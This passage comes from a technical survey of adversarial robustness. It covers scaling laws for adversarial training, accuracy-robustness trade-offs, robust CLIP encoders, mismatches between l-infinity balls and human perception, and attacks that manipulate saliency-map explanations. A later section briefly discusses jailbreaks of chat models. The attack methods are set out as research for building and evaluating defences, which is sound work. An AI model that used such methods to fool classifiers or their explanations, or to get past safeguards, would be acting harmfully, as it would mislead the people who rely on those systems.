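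With n = 3,072, σ = 3.7 and ε = 0.5, the classifier trained on one example has over 99.9% clean accuracy but about 2% robust accuracy. Training on four examples raises robust accuracy to about 85%, and training on ten raises it above 99.9%.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of examples any learning algorithm needs for data of this kind. With fewer than a constant times ε²√n / log n examples, expected robust accuracy is barely above 50%.

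The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the data distribution, however. In a second model, every input value is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and can learn from one example. MNIST digits are nearly binary, which is consistent with the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network.

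CIFAR-10 looks more like the Gaussian case. Schmidt and colleagues' network classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it was mostly robustness that failed to generalise.

### Synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now generate more with diffusion models. The classifier can then train on hundreds of millions of different images, most of them only once or twice, which leaves it little chance to memorise them. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no information about real images beyond what those 50,000 examples and its own design provide, which is presumably why RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data.

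The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features on synthetic and real images. An FID of zero means the statistics match. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the quality of their synthetic images by changing the generator and the number of denoising steps. One generator had an FID of 35.54 with five steps and 1.82 with twenty, and their best generator reached 1.65.

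Better synthetic images can make up for having fewer of them. On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 reached 63.44% robust accuracy, while the same architecture trained with 20 million images from a better generator reached 67.31% in 2023. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the generator may not explain the whole gain.

### A scaling law

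Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the TRADES loss, which mixes clean and attacked performance. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The exponents α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to PGD's step size or the weight in TRADES.

- A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size. The fit gives A = 6.69 and α = 0.24, so doubling the network shrinks this term by about 15%.
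- B′/D^β is the loss due to limited data, with β = 0.23.
- E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of the same quality.

Image quality enters through the last two terms:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse images raise the loss floor E′. They also lower B′, which means that adding more images can remove less of the loss.

For a network with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images at an FID of 1.7, roughly the leader's settings, the three terms are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56. The floor accounts for four fifths of the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a fitted straight line, approximately 1.26 − 0.75L, which gives about 74% here. (That is accuracy under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack.)

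The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size (N) and the number of images seen in training (D). With good synthetic images, N and D should grow at about the same rate, but with the worst images, more of the compute should go to network size. By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large and had seen too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points above the old record. Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on synthetic images.

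A smaller network also takes less compute to run. According to the law, a network half the best size, trained on more images, reaches the same loss with only about 10% more training compute.

### The plateau near 90%

As N and D grow without limit, the loss approaches E′, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy with images at an FID of 1.7 and about 90% with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score roughly 90% on the attacked images.

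They calculate that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Under the fitted law, 10³⁰ operations would train a network with a few trillion parameters to classify CIFAR-10's small images.

The exact height of the plateau is uncertain. The best network has a loss of about 0.70, and the estimate comes from extending the fitted curves to 0.48, far beyond any trained network. A different formula, which fits the poorest images better, gives a floor of 0.52, or about 87% robust accuracy. The experiments also covered only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AdvXL was still improving at its largest scale, although its perturbation budget is half as large and nobody has fitted a comparable law to it. Wherever the plateau is,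 gains from scale alone already require very large amounts of compute.

### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem where no amount of data prevents this.

The label y is again +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. There are also n weak features, each equal to ηy plus noise with standard deviation 1. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

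The strong feature is misleading in 5% of clean examples, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong feature. But an attacked example with a correct strong feature looks the same as one of these clean examples from the opposite class. The classifier therefore gets such attacked examples right at most a fifth of the time, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

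The usual reply is that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict when the classes are well separated. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm, the ε-balls around them don't overlap, so a classifier that gives every point in a ball the correct label of its centre is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. This seems plausible for most photographs at ε = 8/255, because pictures of different things nearly always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value.

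However, measuring the distances between images in a dataset can't prove that the classes are separated, because separation has to hold for every image that could occur. In the construction above, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, far more than 2ε = 0.12, yet accuracy and robustness still conflict. Even if a perfect classifier exists, training may not find it. Tsipras and colleagues similarly argue that although people seem to be both accurate and robust, networks may still get their high scores from fragile features that people ignore, and lose accuracy when training removes those features.

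In experiments, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depended on the amount of training data. It raised accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, because the perturbed images acted as additional examples, but lowered it with the full training sets.

### What the leaderboard models give up

RobustBench lists clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 models. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

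| Leaderboard | Models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind a similar architecture | Ten most robust, behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, since that model may have a better architecture or more training data. Comparing similar architectures is fairer, but for about half of the models Bunzel had to use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, using only exact matches reduces the gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points. These comparisons may also understate the loss, because many of the robust networks trained on millions of synthetic images that were not used to train the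 ordinary ones and might have made them more accurate.

On CIFAR-10, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points. A network trained for certified robustness has the largest, at 54.8 points.

Scale has reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness but has not eliminated it. Between 2018 and 2024, the clean accuracy of the record CIFAR-10 network rose from 87.14% to 93.68%, while its robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points. On ImageNet, AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is 7.1 points below that of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, whereas every ImageNet model on the leaderboard is at least 9.5 points below that ordinary model.

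### Robust vision-language encoders

CLIP can do zero-shot classification, meaning it classifies images without training on a fixed list of classes. It compares an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a frog" and picks the closest phrase. Many chat models that accept images use CLIP's image encoder, so an attack on CLIP can work on them too.

Ordinary CLIP has no robustness at 4/255. Two early methods, TeCoA and FARE, briefly fine-tune the trained encoder on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA uses the class names, while FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to keep an attacked image's features close to the original ones. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses adversarial training throughout the image encoder's training on web data to produce ΔCLIP. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and robust accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of images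 of household objects in unusual positions.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | ObjectNet at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 42.9% |

The ObjectNet column is more informative because TeCoA and FARE, unlike ΔCLIP, were trained on ImageNet. Clean accuracy on ObjectNet falls from 71.7% for ordinary CLIP to 63.3% for ΔCLIP and 39.6% for TeCoA. ΔCLIP is also larger and had much more adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of starting it early.

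The same team then trained LLaVA, a chat model that passes an image encoder's features to a language model, on pictures perturbed to make it predict the wrong next word. Training collapsed with ordinary CLIP as the encoder but succeeded with ΔCLIP, making the chat model more robust than ΔCLIP alone did.

Few groups can afford to train an encoder from scratch, so most work in 2026 still fine-tunes CLIP, often at small perturbation budgets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaces ImageNet with captioned web images. Its ViT-B/16 encoder averages 33.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 56.07% on clean images across 14 datasets. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) notes that earlier fine-tuning studies kept to 1/255, and extends training to 4/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains on COCO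 images and tests on other datasets. Its average robust accuracy is about 12% better than that of methods using class labels at 2/255, and 6.5% better at 4/255. Its advantage over FARE is only 1.2% and 1.4%, respectively.

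## Where the ℓ∞ ball and human perception part

Robust accuracy is based on the assumption that every image in the ball has the same label as the image at its centre. If people would label some of those images differently, the metric can penalise a sensible answer and reward a mistaken one. The ball also excludes many changes that people would hardly notice, and robust accuracy doesn't measure robustness to those changes.

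### Attacked images that people mislabel too

The estimate that people would score about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images comes from a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each misclassified image and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images, and the three people then labelled the unaltered originals.

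The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's was at least 21% lower. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network had withstood the attack. The resulting average was 90.46%, which means that the three people labeled about 64% of the other 2,629 images correctly. GPT-4 labeled 44% of them correctly.

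An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for humans rises to 96.46%.

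A panel this small can show that invalid images exist at 8/255, since anyone can look at the examples, but not how common they are. All three people worked on the project, and the rule for validity can err in both directions. If an image could equally well be a cat or a dog and all four judges guess between the two, it passes as valid 69% of the time. Conversely, some of the 727 images may have been unreadable before anyone altered them, since the network mislabelled about 630 of the originals without any attack and the people got only about 85% to 89% of the originals right.

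The 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness either, because the attack targeted the network, not the people. It matches the plateau that the scaling law predicts with perfect synthetic images, but three judges are too few to draw strong conclusions from the match.

Invalid images probably matter more as networks improve. What looks like faint noise can fool an ordinary network, but fooling a robust one may require adding visible features of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and others in which images made to fool robust networks fooled people more easily.

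Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already tested the assumption in online user studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept their changes within limits used in earlier papers, yet participants often classified the original and the altered image as different digits or objects. However, their ℓ∞ change on CIFAR-10 was 25/255, about three times the current budget of 8/255, so the smaller study is more relevant to that budget.

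### Networks that ignore real changes

AutoAttack searches for images that change the network's answer, so it can't find the opposite failure, an image in the ball that now shows something else although the network's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such images invariance-based adversarial examples and made some from MNIST digits. Their program takes a digit, say an 8, and finds the closest digit from another class, allowing for slight shifts and rotations. It then changes the 8's pixels to match that digit as closely as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

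Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. The table gives the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The customary MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore already too large for some digits, even though most of them stay readable.

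Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 50 digits altered by hand at that budget, its predictions matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, and the original prediction had become wrong for these digits.

More ℓ∞-robust networks did worse on this test. Among the digits that people relabelled at ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched the new labels on 33% and Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network on none. A network that is perfectly robust at 0.3 has to score zero here, because it never changes its answer inside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with ε from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people's labels fell as the training ε rose. The comparison uses only a few dozen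 images, so the percentages are rough. A network trained at 0.2 also kept its answer despite real changes of 0.3 and above more often than an undefended network did, although robustness to ordinary attacks usually disappears just past the training ε.

A better choice of ε can't solve the problem for every image. Suppose the nearest image of another class is at distance 0.35 from some digit, while a harmless alteration of the same digit, such as a faint grey background, is at 0.4. A network that is robust only up to 0.3 may fail on the harmless alteration, and one that is robust up to 0.4 must mislabel the other digit. Avoiding this conflict requires a different distance, one that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. With such a distance, copying the label of the nearest labelled image would classify every new image correctly. Tramèr and colleagues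 conclude that finding this distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

The MNIST test set doesn't reveal the problem because its digits are centred and straightened, and few of them resemble the altered ones. A network can therefore do well on it using features that are more robust than they ought to be. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with whether a shape is an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks' labels match people's more often, though networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

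Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because no network for photographs was robust enough in 2020 to show the effect clearly. The leading CIFAR-10 network may be robust enough. Some of the 7,371 images it classified correctly under AutoAttack could have neighbours in the ball that people would label differently, and AutoAttack wouldn't have searched for those neighbours.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

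Few people will notice if a picture shifts by one pixel. But at a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes a pixel from 0 to 1, so its ℓ∞ size is 1, or 255/255. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift is large in every ℓp norm for most images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that small rotations and shifts still fool networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

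Large changes to colour and texture can also be hard to spot. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers saw an adversarial image beside its original for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. They picked the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

Other simple measures of distance don't fit human vision well either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of when two images become just noticeably different. These included pixel norms, a standard structural similarity index, and distances between a network's internal features. The pixel ℓ3 norm matched those judgements best, but even that varied a lot from image to image.

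The ℓ1-based attack that defeated Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows how much the choice of norm can matter. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack called EAD, which minimises

c · (classification loss) + 0.01 ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where c sets the weight on fooling the classifier. The ℓ1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to all of them. They built the images against three ordinary networks and never used the defended network's gradients. At one setting, 94.5% of the images fooled it. The changes to each successful image added up to about 34 on average, spread over 784 pixels, and the largest single change was 0.97. PGD needed a budget of 0.8 to fool the network nearly every time, and its changes added up to about 270.

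Sharma and Chen say that the EAD images have little visual distortion, but they judged this by looking at examples and ran no user study. The attack goes far outside the ε = 0.3 ball, so their result doesn't contradict the network's robustness within it. Enlarging the ball wouldn't help, because when they retrained the network at ε = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, about what it would get by giving every digit the same label.

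Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same network without trying to keep the changes subtle. They left each digit and a two-pixel border around it unchanged and altered the rest of the background freely. Any reader could still identify the digit, but the network's accuracy was 0%.

### A test on attacks the network has not seen

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far robustness carries over to other kinds of change. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with six attacks that the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training had not included: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the frequencies that JPEG stores, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. These are worst-case attacks. The snow attack, for instance, searches for the snowflake brightness and direction that best fool the network.

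Each attack runs at six strengths. A network's score is its total accuracy across those strengths, as a percentage of the total that adversarial training against the same attack can achieve. In the table, ε is on the 0-to-255 scale, and the last column averages the scores for the six unseen attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
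| ℓ∞, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Up to ε = 4, the usual ImageNet budget, ℓ∞ training improves both the ℓ∞ score and the score on unseen attacks. Going from 4 to 16 raises the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the unseen-attack score by almost five, a decline that measuring only ℓ∞ robustness would miss. Every adversarially trained network in the table still beats the ordinary one on unseen attacks, so the benefits carry over to some extent. But even the best average, from ℓ2 training, is only about half of what training against each attack directly can achieve.

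Kang and colleagues also found that AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits rather than adversarial examples, raised a standard ImageNet network's unseen-attack score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised the score more but reduced clean accuracy.

### Training for several kinds of change at once

One could train on all the attacks that matter. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two ways of doing this. Both run every attack on every training image. The "max" strategy then trains on the attacked version with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. The computation needed for the attacks grows with each kind of perturbation added.

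They also proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another, using a version of a problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues. One strong feature matches the label y = ±1 with probability 0.95, and 10,000 weak features have a mean of 0.03y. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature of a positive example, so that the weak features average −0.03 while the strong feature is still +1 with probability 0.95. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature of a negative example, which makes it +1 with probability 0.95 while the weak features still average −0.03.

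The two attacked examples have the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, no better than it would get by ignoring the input. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts.

Results on real images are less extreme. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a network trained for several kinds of change usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for each kind separately. The exception was MNIST with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, where robust accuracy was only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. The network had learned to resist ℓ∞ changes in a way that masked the gradients the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks rely on, so those attacks produced poor training examples and made the network look robust. Gradient-free attacks exposed the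 problem.

Kang and colleagues found that training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together helped little against their unseen attacks. It raised the best average score from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice the compute of ℓ2 training.

A network that resists each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker combines them, for example by using half the perturbation budget for a rotation and half for noise. Tramèr and Boneh found that combining rotations with ℓ∞ noise produced a stronger attack than either alone, while combining perturbations from two ℓp norms added little on CIFAR-10.

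### Categories far from any photograph

Adversarial training only constrains a network within the ℓ∞ balls around its training images. To see whether robust networks also draw class boundaries where people do, Reznik and colleagues tested them on images well outside these balls. They used an image generator to make images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, each strongly favouring a different class, such as lion and golden retriever. They formed six pairs from four classifiers trained with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, which gave 1,008 images. Sixty participants chose between the two classes and rated their confidence, and ten people judged each image.

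Each classifier agreed with the participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made to target that classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with participants stayed close to 50% even when participants felt certain.

These figures look worse for the classifiers than they are, because the average over all four had to be 50%. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them. The informative result is that no classifier beat the others, as one could have if its boundaries had been much closer to the human ones.

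Seventeen other robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

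The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to human ones. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it does. In that work, when a robust and an ordinary network classified small images differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. The new results suggest that robust networks' categories are still far from human ones, and that a higher leaderboard position is not by itself a sign of progress towards them.

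### Security problem or toy problem

Gilmer and colleagues looked for attackers who need an indistinguishable change, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. Some must preserve the content of a particular image, like someone uploading a compromising photograph of a specific person. Others only have to avoid suspicion, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement or working malware. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can present anything. None of these attackers has to stay within ε of an image that somebody else picked at random.

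Some papers motivated small perturbations with examples in which the attacker has a better option. In one, a driver subtly alters a number plate to avoid traffic fines. But a person may review the photograph if the camera misreads the plate, so the driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the plate and makes it unreadable to people too.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Mądry and colleagues' robust wide CIFAR-10 network mislabels 12.7% of clean images, compared with 4.8% for the same network with ordinary training. The attacker would need about eight tries on average against the robust network and 21 against the ordinary one, so the defence makes this attack easier.

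Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this part of its argument in a separate passage. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. For example, FGSM images make up a vanishingly small part of the input space, but they are easy to compute.

The ℓ∞ problem is easier to justify as basic research. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness to ℓp-bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved". They value it because it is well defined. The budget limits the attacker, a wrong label counts as a successful attack, and gradients give a practical way to search for the worst case. Researchers can therefore compare methods and find out when a defence has failed.

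Attacks on language models have no comparable bound. An image attack needs one because the correct label depends on the image. If an attacker replaced a cat photograph with a dog photograph, a classifier that changed its answer to "dog" would be right. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chat model produce harmful text despite its safeguards, and such text is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. The attacker therefore has no original prompt to stay close to, and researchers usually allow any input. Success is also harder to measure because a person or, often, another language model has to judge whether the output is harmful.

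Rando and colleagues address the argument that the work has become harder because the field is finally working on real security instead of toy problems. They accept that demonstrating a real attack is useful even when "harm" has no exact definition. But they argue that research meant to advance understanding needs narrow, formal problems, and that researchers have little hope of solving broader problems if they can't solve even these.

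This is largely compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' position, since they mainly object to papers that present the toy problem as a security threat. They also doubt that its solutions carry over to other attacks, and the results on unseen attacks partly support that doubt. The invalid CIFAR-10 images weaken the case for using the toy problem to measure progress, because that requires correct labels. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing those images from the benchmark, but an attack on a different network produces different images, so people would have to check the labels again for each new network.

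## Attacks on explanations inside the same ball

A saliency map is a common way to explain why an image classifier chose a label. It scores each input value by its influence on the prediction and displays the scores as a picture. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to the label "malignant". Small perturbations can change these maps even when the label stays the same, and several attacks search for such perturbations by running a modified version of PGD inside an ℓ∞ ball.

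### Three saliency methods

Gradient saliency gives each input value xᵢ the score |∂z/∂xᵢ|, where z is the logit of the predicted class. It needs only one backward pass, and it describes how the network responds to tiny changes in the input x.

Integrated gradients compares x with a baseline image x̄, often a plain black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x̄ to x, then multiplies each entry by the difference between the two images:

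IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂z/∂xᵢ along the line)

The scores add up to z(x) − z(x̄). Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods.

Grad-CAM computes a heatmap from the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids aₖ. Each grid gets a weight wₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ wₖaₖ), enlarged to the size of the image, so it highlights regions rather than single pixels.

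### From changing the label to changing the map

Let I(x) be the saliency map for an image x, and let D measure how much two maps differ. The attacker's problem is to

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) posed this problem in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They chose the ℓ∞ norm because it tightly limits the change to each input value and was already popular.

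The attack keeps PGD's sign steps and clipping but maximizes D instead of the classification loss. The attacker also has to check that the label hasn't changed. Ghorbani and colleagues run the search for a fixed number of steps, then return the point with the largest D among those that kept the original label. Their objective does not penalize points where the label changes.

ReLU networks need one more change. To climb D, the attacker has to know how the gradient itself changes with the input, which takes second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, because the gradient is constant within each linear region. For gradient saliency, the search would never leave its starting point, and a careless evaluation would find the map perfectly stable. This is gradient masking again, and the remedy resembles BPDA. The attacker replaces each ReLU with the smooth function

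softplus_β(u) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βu))

which is close to ReLU when β is large but has a non-zero second derivative. After finding a perturbation on the smoothed network, the attacker tests it on the original one.

### A map that flips over a distance of 0.02

Take a model with two inputs and the output

f(a, b) = max(2a + b, a + 2b)

At (0.51, 0.49) the first expression is larger, and at (0.49, 0.51) the second is larger. The output is 1.51 at both points, but the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the more important input changes from a to b. Each input moved by only 0.02, or about 5/255.

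The same function can be written with a single ReLU, as 2a + b + ReLU(b − a). At the first point b − a is −0.02, so the ReLU is off and its second derivative is zero. Replacing the ReLU with softplus at β = 100 gives a smoothed gradient of (1.88, 1.12) there. The importance of a then falls at a rate of 10.5 as a decreases or as b increases, so the attacker lowers a and raises b. Two steps of 0.01 reach the second point.

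Whether integrated gradients helps depends on the baseline. From a baseline of (0, 0), the line to each point stays on one side of the kink at a = b, so the scores flip from (1.02, 0.49) to (0.49, 1.02). From a baseline of (0.2, 0), the line to the second point is past the kink only for the last 9% of its length, so the scores change much less, from (0.62, 0.49) to about (0.55, 0.56).

### Moving the focus from a truck to a cloud

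Ghorbani and colleagues attacked a SqueezeNet classifier on 512 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. They scaled every map so that its scores added up to 1, which means that an attack has to shift importance between pixels and can't succeed by making the whole map stronger or weaker. They tried three objectives:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k input values that scored highest in the original map.
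- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker has chosen.

Each attack took 300 steps of 0.5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, with budgets of up to 8. In one targeted example, the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the focus of the explanation map had moved to a cloud above the truck.

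Ghorbani and colleagues averaged two measures over all 512 photographs. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The top-1,000 intersection is the fraction of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common. As a baseline, they moved every pixel by +ε or −ε at random.

Even the random changes at ε = 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place. This held for gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were far more effective on both measures.

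Random noise displaced most of the top pixels without substantially changing the overall shape of the maps, so a low overlap doesn't always mean that a map looks different. Ghorbani and colleagues reported that the shift in the centre of mass matched people's impression of change better than overlap did. The mass-centre attack, which maximises this shift, did best by that measure.

Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, and CIFAR-10 maps were harder to change than ImageNet maps.

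Influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating how much each training image contributed to it, are also open to a version of the fast gradient sign method. The influence of one training image is a single number, so an attacker can linearise it and take one step of ε against the sign of its gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues tried this on a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers, targeting the influence of the top three training images. At ε = 8, an average of only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to roses.

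### High dimension, and the choice of measure

To explain these results, Ghorbani and colleagues start from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. A small perturbation changes the gradient by about Hδ. For a linear model H is zero, and the map can't change at all. They then take the score g(w·x), a linear function followed by a curve g. With δ = ε·sign(w), the relative change in each feature's importance is

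ε‖w‖₁ · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If the ℓ2 norm of w stays fixed, this grows with the number of input dimensions, much like the change in a linear classifier's score.

The example doesn't quite support the conclusion, though. Every feature's score changes by the same factor, so the map doesn't change once the scores are scaled to add up to 1, as they are in the experiments. Importance can move from one pixel to another only if the model's gradient can change direction, as in the model with the kink at a = b.

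For deeper networks, Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the one that changes the prediction fastest. They describe the two directions as orthogonal, which helps explain why an attack can change the map a lot without changing the label.

The choice of D also affects how successful an attack looks. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which gives the attacker an ℓ2 budget, shows that an ℓp distance between maps can mislead. In one of its image examples, one altered map shared 92% of its top 50 features with the original map and another shared only 36%. The second was closer to the original in ℓp distance, because that distance weights all features equally, including those nobody would look at.

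### Choosing the whole map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Their attacker picks an entire target map hₜ and minimises

‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation method and g the network's output. The second term takes the place of the label check and keeps all the class probabilities nearly constant. There is no ℓ∞ ball. The search starts at the original image, and after each step the attacker only clips the image to the valid pixel range. Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how similar the two images were.

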